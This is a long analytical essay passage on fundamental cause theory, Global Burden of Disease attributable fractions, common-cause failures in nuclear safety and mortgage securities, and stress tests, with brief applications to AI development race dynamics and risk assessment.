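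Monasteries also required candidates to pass health checks, which probably kept out the sickest men of low status and would have narrowed the gap from the start. The gap may also have been small because monastic life was bad for the padres rather than good for the brothers. Schmitz and colleagues think this unlikely, because earlier research on deaths between 1984 and 1998 found that highly educated monks lived about as long as highly educated men outside, while less educated monks lived longer than less educated men outside.

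The result fits fundamental cause theory, but it would also fit an ordinary list of risk factors. Monastic life equalises diet, housing, healthcare, stress and most job hazards, so the gap should vanish if those five things caused it. The study adds evidence from a long period in which the main causes of death changed greatly, yet no new gap opened up among men who had little chance to use their status to protect themselves.

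### A cash transfer that did not improve health

If low status harms health through a lack of resources, giving people resources should help. Baby's First Years, a randomised trial in four American metropolitan areas, tested this by giving money to 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line, recruited shortly after they gave birth. Researchers assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and the other 600 to receive $20, with no conditions on how they spent it. The larger payment raised the average family's income by 18%.

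Duncan, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) found in *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* that after four years the cash transfers had not improved the health of the mothers or their children. They measured the mothers' anxiety, depression and body mass index, the children's body mass index, and an index of the children's general health, illnesses and chronic conditions. Based on earlier research, they had expected improvements in the children of about 0.2 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The 95% confidence intervals rule out improvements larger than 0.1 standard deviations in anxiety, depression and the children's health index, but they don't rule out improvements of up to about 0.2 in body mass index.

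An earlier report on the trial, *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers*, suggests where the link between money and health may have failed. In the first three years, household income rose and poverty fell, but mothers did not report significantly less economic hardship. They did spend more time on enriching activities with their children. There were also signs of a benefit to the children's brain activity at about 12 months, but *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* reports no effect on the main measure at age 4.

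Defenders of the theory could point out that money is only one of the resources Link and Phelan list, and that the payments left most of the families poor or nearly so. They could also point out that four-year-olds are mostly healthy whatever their parents earn (only 3.5% of the mothers reported that their child had asthma), so any benefit might take decades to appear. The trial's analysis plan, Baby's First Years' *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026), covers further data collection at ages 6 and 8.

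These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. Link and Phelan do not specify how much a given amount of money, over a given period, should improve health, so a disappointing trial can always be explained as too small or too short. That estimate is what matters for choosing between policies, because even if poverty is the most powerful cause of disease, $4,000 a year might do more good if spent on something else.

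Other research on income is more encouraging. Duncan and colleagues cite studies in which expansions of the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American subsidy for low earners, were associated with healthier births and better mental health among mothers. But the credit goes only to people with earnings and typically draws more people into work, so the benefit may not have come from the money alone. In poorer countries, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies testing effects of cash transfers* found small improvements in children's cognitive, language and gross motor skills after an average of 3.6 years. Payments that were larger relative to income were associated with better cognitive results. This suggests that the size of the payment matters, though these studies measured development rather than disease.

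Downstream measures can disappoint too. Schmitz and colleagues cite trials of breastfeeding promotion and exercise programmes in which people of higher status benefited more. Such programmes can widen the health gap between status groups even while improving everyone's health.

### Objections to the river

The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger argued in 2008 that researchers should stop calling causes "proximal" (close to the disease) or "distal" (far from it). Her example, which Frakt quotes at length in *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm*, is a cigarette. It is burning tobacco that carries carcinogens into the lungs and, at the same time, a profitable product that companies advertise and governments tax, so it makes little sense to place one of these aspects far upstream of the other. Krieger believes that the upstream metaphor confuses distance in space, distance in time, level of organisation and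 strength of effect, and she would rather talk about levels, pathways and power.

Ross and Kendler, in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, agree that people often confuse a cause's position on a causal path with its strength or with how easily it can be changed. But they would keep the words "proximal" and "distal" and define them better, using "distal" only for position. Poverty is distal to cholera because it affects who is exposed to the bacteria. Genes and a stressful environment can be parallel causes of an illness, with neither working through the other. Strength and ease of change are separate questions. Ross and Kendler note, for example, that restrictions on the marketing and availability of alcohol reduce alcoholism more than treating individuals does. They also doubt that "levels" is any clearer than the words it would replace. On vocabulary alone, theirs is the stronger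 argument, since a causal graph already defines position this way.

A more serious objection to the upstream metaphor is that causes can run in both directions. Frakt points out that income affects where people live and work, which in turn affects their income. If illness also makes people poorer, then good hospitals reduce poverty, and a downstream measure has an upstream effect. An analysis that left out this feedback would undervalue the hospitals.

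*Framing action to reduce health inequalities* (McMahon, 2021) reviews 24 articles that use the metaphor and reports this complaint and two others. One is that the metaphor leaves no room for people's own choices. The other comes from the sociologist Olle Lundberg, who argues that "upstream" originally meant acting earlier, before people are in the water, rather than acting on larger social forces. On that reading, vaccinating one child is an upstream measure. McMahon replies that every metaphor breaks down under scrutiny, and that it matters more whether this one persuades people outside the field to see the social causes of disease. That is a fair defence of the metaphor as a slogan, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to estimate what a policy would do.

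Van Schalkwyk and colleagues defend the image differently. They would replace the river with a canal, because people built the institutions that make some lives more dangerous than others and can rebuild them. Their version also puts human choice back upstream, among the companies and governments that shape everyone else's options.

In *Conceptualizing the Mechanisms of Social Determinants of Health*, Thimm-Kaiser, Benzekri and Guilamo-Ramos (2023) stress that disadvantage does not determine anyone's health. People with the same education often differ greatly in health, as do communities with the same health services. They also find that few ways of countering social causes have been rigorously tested. They therefore recommend working on the mechanisms through which these causes affect health while trying to remove the causes themselves. This is more cautious than Link and Phelan's position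 that changing the effects of a fundamental cause requires changing the cause itself.

### Would an AI race find new routes to harm?

Other researchers have already used the theory's features to test new candidates for fundamental causes. *Stigma as a Social Determinant of Health*, for instance, derives five criteria from the theory and applies them to stigma. In principle, race dynamics would meet the first two of Link and Phelan's features fairly easily, since they could contribute to several hazards through several mediators.

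The third feature, flexible resources, fits less well. Poverty is a lack of resources, whereas competitive pressure is a reason to spend them on something other than safety. The nearest equivalent is probably slack. A developer in a close race has little spare time, money or staff attention to direct at whatever danger turns up next.

AI certainly meets Link and Phelan's condition that the system keeps changing. If slack works like wealth, researchers should also be able to observe replacement. Suppose a law requires every developer to test each new model for twelve weeks. If race dynamics do harm only by shortening tests, the law solves the problem. But managers still under pressure to release models quickly might assign fewer people to the tests, postpone security work or cut back on monitoring after release. Researchers could list these other precautions before the law took effect and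 track them afterwards. If replacement were happening, the precautions the law did not cover would decline, most steeply at the developers with the closest rivals. If they held steady, the comparison with poverty would look much weaker.

A third possibility is that a testing rule that binds every developer would make the race itself less intense, whereas clean water did not make anyone less poor. A company that spends twelve weeks on testing loses less if its rivals have to do the same. It might then have more time for security, so protecting one precaution would strengthen others. Whether this happened would depend on how many rivals the rule covered and how well regulators enforced it.

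The methods of health research would be much harder to apply to AI than the prediction. There are far fewer leading AI developers than there were monks or Scots, and they constantly influence one another. Bhavsar and colleagues explain that causal comparisons normally assume that treating one person does not change another's outcome. Organ transplants can violate this assumption, because a kidney that goes to one patient is not available to the next. In a race, the assumption fails almost by definition. If researchers could persuade one randomly chosen developer to slow down, its rivals might ease off or try to pull ahead, so they could not serve as an untreated comparison group.

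The testing law would be worth having, even with clear evidence of replacement, if it prevented more harm than the new routes caused, as the clean water did. Health researchers who study inequality want to know why the gap between rich and poor persists, but a government worried about AI mainly wants fewer disasters. The law could achieve that even if developers in a close race remained more dangerous than those with no rivals, just as the poor in the invented city kept dying at a higher rate than the better-off.

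## Dividing the blame for disease: the Global Burden of Disease study

Link and Phelan explained why poverty keeps harming health, but their theory doesn't predict how much illness a country would avoid by reducing it. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), which has more than 14,000 collaborators, makes such estimates for dozens of other causes. Its latest edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), covers 204 countries and territories up to 2023.

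The study measures ill health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they live in poor health, weighted by the severity of the illness. The world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023. The study attributes 45.5% of them to its 88 risk factors, including 8.4% to high blood pressure, 8.2% to airborne particles and 5.8% to smoking.

The Global Burden of Disease study lists diseases and risk factors separately. It assigns each disability-adjusted life year (DALY) to exactly one disease or injury, so the DALYs on the disease list add up to the world total. It then gives each risk factor a share of the DALYs already on that list. The 2026 survey of AI risks used a single list that included both competition and the hazards it may lead to.

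*On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* objects that the one-disease rule makes diseases look independent when they rarely are. Curing a disease might not avert all the DALYs listed under it, for instance because some of the patients would soon die of something else.

### From exposure to attributable burden

*The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* (Rigaud, Buekers and colleagues, 2024) points out that even lung cancer in a smoker has no feature that proves tobacco caused it. Researchers therefore can't count smoking deaths from death certificates. Instead they use comparative risk assessment, which compares the real population with an imagined one that has less exposure to the risk factor.

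*Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) uses smoking to explain the steps. Researchers define the exposure, including whether pipes count, and measure it, usually by asking a sample of people how much they smoke. They decide which diseases smoking causes. For each disease, they need a relative risk, meaning how many times as likely smokers are to get it as non-smokers. They also choose a comparison level, the exposure of the imagined population, which for smoking is zero.

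These inputs give the attributable fraction, the share of the disease that would disappear if exposure fell to the comparison level. Multiplying it by the DALYs for that disease gives the attributable burden. For an exposure that people either have or don't have, with a comparison level of zero, the fraction is

$$AF = \frac{p(RR-1)}{1+p(RR-1)}$$

where $p$ is the share of the population with the exposure and $RR$ is the relative risk. Suppose that half of 2,000 people have an exposure that triples a 1% risk. There will be 10 cases among the 1,000 people without it and 30 among the 1,000 with it. If nobody had the exposure, there would be 20 cases instead of 40, so the attributable fraction is 50%.

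Rigaud and colleagues note that a weak risk factor can cause more disease than a strong one if it is more common. By the formula, a factor that multiplies risk by five but affects 5% of people accounts for 17% of cases, while one that multiplies risk by 1.5 but affects 60% accounts for 23%. If everyone is exposed, as with outdoor air pollution, $p$ is 1 and the fraction is $(RR-1)/RR$, which depends only on the relative risk.

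The relative risk has to measure what the exposure does, not what happens to accompany it. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* makes this explicit by writing the fraction with Pearl's notation for an intervention. Leaving out the patient's age, which the original includes, it is

$$AF = \frac{P(y) - P(y \mid do(x_0))}{P(y)}$$

where $x_0$ is the comparison level.

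The estimates are often very uncertain. In the latest edition, salty diets account for 1.4% of DALYs, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 3.3%, and their rank among risk factors could be anywhere from 8th to 41st. In Think Global Health's *Around the World Chronic Diseases Are Rising*, the epidemiologist Prabhat Jha calls the global risk factor estimates "not reliable" because they depend on complex models with sparse data. This is a serious objection to the estimates, but it doesn't apply to the rules for combining them.

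### Choosing the comparison level

Blood pressure can't be zero, so researchers compare it with the healthiest level, which Plass and colleagues put at about 120 mmHg for systolic pressure. GBD generally uses the level that would minimise risk, whether or not any country could reach it.

The choice is much less obvious for air pollution. Rigaud and colleagues list ten scenarios from a study of Grenoble and Lyon. One lowers fine particles by one microgram per cubic metre, and another brings them down to 4.9 micrograms, roughly the level with no human emissions. Many earlier studies used the World Health Organization's guideline of 10 micrograms, which the organisation cut to 5 in 2021. Using the new guideline increases the number of deaths attributed to the same air. Plass and colleagues cite estimates for the Nordic countries that range from 1,800 to 18,000 deaths, depending on the assumed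 relationship between particles and mortality. Some versions of that relationship count no harm below a threshold, which matters a lot where the air is already fairly clean.

When the comparison level is a lower exposure $p'$ rather than zero, the formula becomes

$$AF = \frac{(p-p')(RR-1)}{1+p(RR-1)}$$

In the earlier example, cutting the exposed share of the population from a half to a quarter would prevent 25% of cases. Two analysts could report 50% and 25% and disagree only about which level of exposure to compare against.

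An attributable fraction also doesn't predict what a policy would achieve. If every smoker quit tonight, past smoking would still cause cancer for years. The 2015 edition of the study, *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, suggests that feasible or cost-effective exposure levels might be better than minimum-risk levels for estimating avoidable harm. A policy's effect also depends on what replaces the hazard. Rigaud and colleagues give the example of a ban on the chemical bisphenol A, after which manufacturers might switch to bisphenol S, which may also be harmful.

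### Why the fractions can exceed 100%

Plass and colleagues list the attributable fractions for ischaemic heart disease in the European Union in 2019. Diet and high blood pressure each account for 56%, high LDL cholesterol for 48% and tobacco for 27%. Adding the remaining factors brings the total to 269%. For lung cancer, they report a total of 133% in the text, but the entries in their table add up to 125%.

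Each of the fractions could still be correct. Suppose a man has a fatal heart attack that either a better diet or never smoking would have prevented. His death counts in full towards both the fraction for diet and the fraction for tobacco, because each fraction estimates what would happen if only that factor changed. Adding the fractions counts his death twice, so the sum has no useful meaning.

According to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, researchers still debate whether totals above 100% are acceptable. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* treats the overlap as good news, because a disease with several causes offers several opportunities for prevention.

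But some excess totals do come from a mistake. In *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20% of a population have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. The formula gives 16.7% and 37.5%, or 54.2% in total, yet removing both exposures would prevent only 44.4% of cases. The formula is wrong for this population because it assumes that everyone without the first exposure is at the lowest risk, when many of them are at triple risk from the second. Counting the cases directly gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to the correct 44.4%. The paper instead presents the excess as a general feature of attributable fractions.

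To estimate what would happen if several factors disappeared together, researchers multiply what each would leave behind:

$$AF_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - AF_i)$$

If three risk factors have attributable fractions of 40%, 30% and 50%, removing the first leaves 60% of the disease. Removing the second leaves 70% of that, and removing the third leaves half of what remains, or 21% of the original total. The combined fraction is therefore 79%, whereas adding the three fractions would give 120%.

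This correction assumes that the factors occur and act independently. Plass and colleagues note that smoking and drinking occur together almost twice as often as they would by chance. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* uses the same formula and warns that correlated exposures can make the combined figure too high. The formula gives about 97% when applied to all the heart disease fractions, which means that hardly any heart disease would remain without these factors. That is hard to believe, partly because a bad diet does much of its damage by raising blood pressure and cholesterol, which are already on the list.

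### Factors that act through one another

GBD corrects for this with a mediation matrix, a table of how much of one factor's effect passes through another. Each entry, or mediation factor, lies between 0 and 1. Before combining the fractions, researchers reduce each one by the part that passes through other factors in the calculation:

$$AF_{\text{combined}} = 1 - \prod_i \left(1 - AF_i \prod_m (1 - MF_{im})\right)$$

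Here $MF_{im}$ is the share of factor $i$'s effect that passes through factor $m$. Suppose diet accounts for 20% of a disease and high blood pressure for 40%. If they were independent, the combined fraction would be 52%. If half of diet's effect passes through blood pressure, diet's fraction is reduced to 10% before the two are combined, and the result is 46%. If all of it does, the combined fraction is 40%, the same as for blood pressure alone.

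The study treats milk and calcium in this last way. It assumes that drinking too little milk does harm only through a lack of calcium, so milk adds nothing to their combined fraction. Milk still matters, because people who drank more of it would get more calcium, and milk's own attributable fraction includes that benefit. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* (Murray, Aravkin and colleagues, 2020) calculates the burden of individual factors first and corrects for mediation only when combining them.

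The matrix now covers 165 pairs of a risk factor and a disease, and its entries can change as evidence accumulates. Earlier editions assumed that lead causes ischaemic heart disease only by raising blood pressure, but the latest edition estimates lead's effect on the disease directly.

Even the study's three broad groups of risk factors overlap substantially in the disease burden they account for. Behavioural risks account for 28.9% of all DALYs, metabolic risks such as high blood pressure for 18.1%, and environmental and occupational risks for 16.0%. These shares add up to 63%, but the three groups together account for 45.5%.

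Some purposes, such as dividing a bill, do require shares that add up. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, split a combined fraction by putting the factors in order. In the example where half of diet's effect passes through blood pressure, diet would get 20 of the 46 points if counted first but only 6 if counted second. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights, summing to exactly 100%, for different combinations of causes. But a factor's share is then no longer the amount of disease that would disappear without it, which a government needs to know when choosing a policy.

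### Why income and education are mostly missing

GBD includes some social harms, such as bullying and violence between partners. But income and education appear mainly in an index of development that the collaborators use to group countries. In the 2015 edition, they announced plans to add educational attainment as a risk factor, but after eight more years of data it is still not among the 88 risk factors.

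The gap exists because poverty is hard to fit into the method, not because its importance is in doubt. *Socioeconomic status and the 25 × 25 risk factors*, a study of 1.7 million people, describes low socioeconomic status as one of the strongest predictors of early death. *Burden of type 2 diabetes attributed to lower educational levels in Sweden* lists criteria that researchers have used to select risk factors. A factor should be a likely cause, measurable, open to change, and neither too specific nor too broad. The effect of education depends on a country's health and welfare systems, so the level of education with the lowest risk may differ between places and change over time.

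Plass and colleagues add that it isn't clear how to measure education. The measure could be years of schooling, its quality, a diploma, or even the parents' education. The ideal to compare against might be a certain number of years for everyone, or simply no inequality. Because education affects smoking, diet and many other risks, its attributable fraction could be very large if researchers ignored mediation.

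The problems of definition are real, but the other reasons are weaker. Governments can change incomes and schooling through policy, as noted in the study of 1.7 million people, and the mediation matrix is designed to account for overlap with other factors. *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors*, the 2021 edition, adds a factor only if there is good data on exposure and strong evidence of an effect. This is a sensible way to avoid false claims, but it favours causes close to the disease, which are usually easier to measure.

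A health minister who relies on the list can see how much harm smoking, high blood pressure and lead each do, but not whether better schooling would reduce all three. The list has no estimate for schooling, and the minister could easily mistake that for an estimate of zero. The minister also can't assume that social conditions explain the 54.5% of DALYs that the study leaves unattributed, because poverty also works through the 88 factors. If fundamental cause theory is right, a list of today's mediators will also miss any new mediators that replace them.

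### Two lists for AI

An AI assessment could keep two lists, as GBD does. The first would contain hazards, such as the theft of a dangerous model, with each expected harm entered once. The second would contain upstream factors, such as race dynamics, each with the share of those harms that would disappear if the factor were at a stated comparison level.

The share for race dynamics should be a total effect, including the harm racing causes through shortened testing and weakened security. But an assessor should never add this share to the harms on the first list, because it is made up of harms already counted there. Shortened testing could have its own entry on the second list, and anyone estimating the effect of reducing both racing and shortened testing would need to correct for mediation.

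Filling in the second list would be difficult. If all the leading developers are racing, $p$ is close to 1 and the attributable fraction depends almost entirely on the relative risk. With so few developers to compare, the estimate of relative risk would have to come largely from expert judgement, and the assessment should give a wide range for it.

GBD's usual comparison level would also be awkward, because a world with no rivals might not be the safest one. A more useful comparison might be a level of racing that an agreement could plausibly achieve.

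If racing could also lead to a war between states, the assessor would have to add that war to the first list before attributing any part of it to racing.

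## Reactor safeguards and mortgage defaults: failures with a shared cause

An attributable fraction estimates how much harm a cause adds, but not whether the harm comes in small pieces or all at once. Nuclear engineers and bankers need to know both, because they rely on failures not happening together. A reactor has a second pump in case the first one fails, and a bank can absorb a few bad loans a year but not a few hundred. Both professions have learned from experience that a shared cause can disable both pumps or make hundreds of borrowers default in the same year.

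### A candle at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were resealing a hole in the wall between the Unit 1 reactor building and the cable spreading room, which was directly below the control room. They had broken the original seal to run extra cables through. *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), a bulletin from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how they checked a temporary seal for air leaks by holding a candle to it. The polyurethane foam seal caught fire, as did the cables.

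The plant had two separate sets of safety equipment so that if one failed, the other could take over. But the fire damaged control cables belonging to both, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. The operators had to improvise, lowering the pressure in the reactor until a condensate booster pump could supply enough water to cool it.

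The emergency pumps themselves were sound, but a fire could reach the cables of both trains. An engineer who had multiplied the two trains' failure rates would have got a very small number that did not account for such a fire.

### Fault trees and the beta factor

Engineers estimate the chance of such an accident with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event, such as a loss of cooling, and works back to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, so engineers multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and adding their probabilities is approximately correct if they are small. A reactor with two pumps on one power supply loses cooling if pumps A and B both fail, or if the power supply fails.

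Engineers can give the shared power supply its own place in the tree because they know about it. They can't list every bad batch of bearings or every technician who might miscalibrate both pumps on the same afternoon. Such problems can lead to common-cause failures, in which two or more components fail within a short time for one shared reason. Engineers estimate how likely these failures are from experience.

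NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the regulator's handbook for its own analysts, describes the simplest method. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables the whole group. If each of two safeguards fails with probability $Q$, the chance that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \big[(1-\beta)Q\big]^2 + \beta Q$$

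Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, $\beta$ is zero and both fail together once in a million demands. If 10% of failures are shared, $\beta$ is 0.1 and both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, nearly always from the shared cause. This is about a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent.

The beta factor also changes what an inspector should conclude from finding one safeguard broken. If failures are independent, the chance that the other is broken too is still one in 1,000, but with a beta of 10% it is about one in ten. When NRC analysts assess a real failure, they are supposed to account for this in their estimate for the surviving equipment.

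The method is crude for larger groups because it allows only for one component failing alone or all of them failing together. The NRC therefore uses the alpha-factor model, a refinement with a separate parameter for each number of components that fail at once. For a pair tested at different times, the parameter for a double failure equals beta.

### What reactors have recorded

American reactors provide decades of data on these parameters. Using data from 1997 to 2015, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) puts the average shared fraction at about 2% for a pair of components, 0.5% for three and 0.25% for four. The average for a pair was 4% in data from 1991 to 2005. If each component again fails once in 1,000 demands, NRC's formulas and the 1997 to 2015 fractions give the following chances that every component fails.

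| Redundant components | If failures are independent | With average shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 47,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 210,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 400,000 |

If components failed independently, each extra one would make total failure a thousand times rarer. In practice, the third makes it between four and five times rarer, and the fourth not quite twice as rare. Almost all the remaining risk comes from shared causes, which adding another identical pump does little to prevent.

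The shared fraction varies widely around the average. For a pair of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, it is only 1%. It is 15% for a pair of travelling screens, which keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, when extreme conditions clog them. This makes sense because a mass of seagrass reaches every screen at once. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, sort failures by cause and find the same pattern. Their starting estimates are two to three times the general ones for environmental causes, and about half the general ones for faults inside a component. A single estimate of how correlated failures are can therefore be badly wrong for a particular cause.

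Common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that with so few events, the parameters are becoming harder to estimate. The decline doesn't show that the shared fraction fell by the same proportion, because that fraction also depends on the number of single failures.

### Separation and diversity

After the fire, the NRC tried to prevent more fires and also made new rules requiring plants to protect redundant cables from the same fire, for example by keeping them 20 feet apart or putting barriers between them. Fires could still start, but this shared cause was less likely to reach both trains. The records compiled by Ma and Kvarfordt suggest that no single defence is enough. They list better maintenance most often as a remedy, followed by changes to how equipment connects, closer monitoring and more diverse equipment.

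Using equipment of different designs gives only limited protection against shared failures. In 1998 the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The plant had two kinds of pump so that one fault would not stop both, but their internal parts were similar. The NRC's handbook also notes that diesel generators of different designs may still share a maintenance crew and surroundings.

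Distance between components helps more. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. For now, it tells analysts to multiply the usual parameters by 0.1 when they consider failures across units, and to treat the result as uncertain.

Software is harder to protect through redundancy. Ma and colleagues give redundant software performing the same function as one possible source of common-cause failure in a digital control system. Two identical pumps can wear out at different times, but two identical programs given the same input will normally make the same mistake, so a second copy protects against a broken computer but not against a bug.

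### One hundred mortgages

A bank that wants to turn risky loans into a safe investment can use something very like redundancy. It pools many loans and sells claims on the pool, called tranches, ranked by priority. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche takes losses only after they have exhausted the tranches below it.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates this with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of defaulting. The bonds are pooled and split into two tranches, and the senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, that happens 1% of the time, so pooling turns two risky bonds into one fairly safe security and one very risky one. If the bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, which makes it as risky as either bond alone.

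With more loans, the assumption of independence matters much more. For example, a security might be backed by 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default in a given year, and pay in full unless 15 or more default. If defaults are independent, the security fails in about 0.014% of years.

Now suppose that one year in five brings a slump. The chance of default is 17% in a slump and 2% in other years, so the average is still 5%:

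$$0.2 \times 17\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 5\%$$

Fifteen defaults almost never happen in an ordinary year, but they happen in about three out of four slump years. The security therefore fails in about 15% of years, roughly a thousand times as often as before. Coval and colleagues reproduce the default rates that the rating agency Fitch associates with each of its grades. By those rates, a security that fails in 0.014% of years would be good enough for AAA, the top grade, while one that fails in 15% would be about right for CC, the second-lowest.

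An analyst could not detect the mistake from records of a few good years. The analyst would also underestimate the average default rate from those records, but even someone who knew the exact average would be wrong about the security.

### The one-factor model

The slump example has only two states of the economy. The one-factor model, which the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek developed, allows for a continuous range. It gives borrower $i$ a score

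$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

where $M$ is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and $Z_i$ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and the borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold chosen to give the right average default rate, $p$. The correlation $\rho$ measures how much the shared factor matters. At zero, every default is a private misfortune. At one, everybody defaults together or nobody does.

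For a given state of the economy, the chance of default is

$$p(M) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p) - \sqrt{\rho}\,M}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Once $M$ is fixed, the borrowers' defaults are independent, as with any common cause.

The international bank capital rules, Basel II and III, use this formula for banks that estimate their own credit risks. The rules set $M$ to a value so bad that a worse one should occur only once in 1,000 years, and require enough capital to cover the resulting losses beyond those the bank already expects. For home loans they generally set $\rho$ at 0.15. With an average default rate of 5%, the formula then gives a default rate of 31% in the bad year. A $\rho$ of 0.04 would give 15%, and 0.30 would give 52%. The bank's average losses are the same in all three cases, so it may not be able to determine which $\rho$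 applies even from years of accurate accounts.

### How the ratings went wrong

The rating agencies used versions of the same model. Coval and colleagues simulated a pool of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of default over five years, and assumed investors recover half the value of any bond that defaults. The senior tranche loses money only after the pool has lost 12%, and it earns a AAA rating at the starting correlation of 20%. Its rating drops to the single-A range at a correlation of 40%, to the BBB range at 60%, and to BB, which is below investment grade, at 80%.

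(Their 20% appears to be $\sqrt{\rho}$ rather than $\rho$. At least one bond defaults in 97.5% of their simulations, which matches the formula above with a $\rho$ of 0.04, whereas a $\rho$ of 0.20 would give about 85%. If so, their 40% corresponds to a $\rho$ of 0.16, about what the Basel rules assume for mortgages.)

The senior tranche may lose its rating, but its expected payoff hardly changes. Banks created a more serious problem when they pooled the middle tranches of many such deals and divided them up again, because this turns a small error about the original loans into a very large one. In the simulation, the middle tranche of this second pool starts at AAA and drops to the B range when the correlation rises from 20% to 40%.

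The agencies could also misjudge the default rate of the underlying bonds. If that rate rises from 5% to 7.5% while correlation stays the same, the same twice-divided tranche drops from AAA to the BBB range. At 10%, it loses half of its expected payoff. Coval and colleagues think that the agencies misjudged both default rates and correlation. Subprime lending, meaning loans to borrowers with poor credit, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so there was little history from which to estimate either. The borrowers' credit quality was also getting worse, and many pools contained loans from the same regions and years.

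In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in deals of this kind, known as asset-backed collateralised debt obligations, including 14% of those it had originally rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 ended up as junk. Correlation doesn't explain all of this, since worse loans would have done a lot of damage even with the right value of $\rho$.

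Even a correct rating would not have shown whether a security was likely to default in a general slump. Pooling many loans cancels out the bad luck of individual borrowers and leaves mostly the risk of such a slump. Two securities can have the same chance of default and the same grade, even though one fails at random and the other fails only when its owner is also losing money on everything else. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should have demanded much higher returns on the second kind.

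### When falling prices force sales

In the one-factor model, the economy affects borrowers but not the reverse. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, distinguishes shocks from outside a system, such as earthquakes, from failures that the system generates itself. Collapsed buildings don't make another earthquake more likely, but in a financial crisis the first failures can cause the next ones.

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $95 of debts, leaving $5 of capital, and must keep its capital at 5% of its assets. The price of its assets then falls by 1%. It now has $99 of assets and $4 of capital, which is enough to support only $80 of assets, so it has to sell $19 of them. Selling is prudent for one bank, but if many banks hold the same assets and sell at once, the price falls again and they all have to sell more.

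If each 1% fall forces sales that push the price down by another $f$ per cent, the total fall is

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f} \text{ per cent}$$

as long as $f$ is below 1. With an $f$ of 0.5 the original shock doubles, and with 0.9 it grows tenfold. At 1 or more the sum has no limit, and prices keep falling until somebody with money steps in or there is nobody left who has to sell. Coval and colleagues mention such fire sales as one reason why investors recovered less from mortgage securities than they had expected.

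Banks' losses are therefore correlated partly because of how the banks respond to losses. The correlation can be low for years and jump in a crisis, so it is dangerous to estimate it from quiet periods.

### Supervising the whole system

Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own. Some economists had already argued for also monitoring the financial system as a whole, including Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, in a 2000 speech. The crisis persuaded governments to adopt this "macroprudential" approach. Two of its main tools are stress tests and countercyclical capital buffers.

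In a stress test, a regulator invents a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with collapsing house prices, and works out how it would affect every large bank at once. This resembles an intervention on a causal graph, so the regulator doesn't need to know how likely the recession is or how correlated the banks' losses have been.

American regulators tested the 19 largest bank groups in 2009 and found that ten needed a combined $75 billion of extra capital. Most raised it from private investors, and confidence in the banks improved. It's hard to say how much the test contributed, because the government had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise its own, and the Federal Reserve was supporting markets in several other ways.

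Other stress tests passed banks that were soon in serious trouble. Ireland's two largest banks passed the European test in July 2010, and in November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and was asking for state help by October. A test can also use the wrong scenario. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 had interest rates falling, but they rose steeply. Silicon Valley Bank, which had not yet had to take the test, failed in March 2023 after heavy losses on its bonds. A stress test can show which banks would survive a given disaster, but it gives little reassurance that they would survive a different one.

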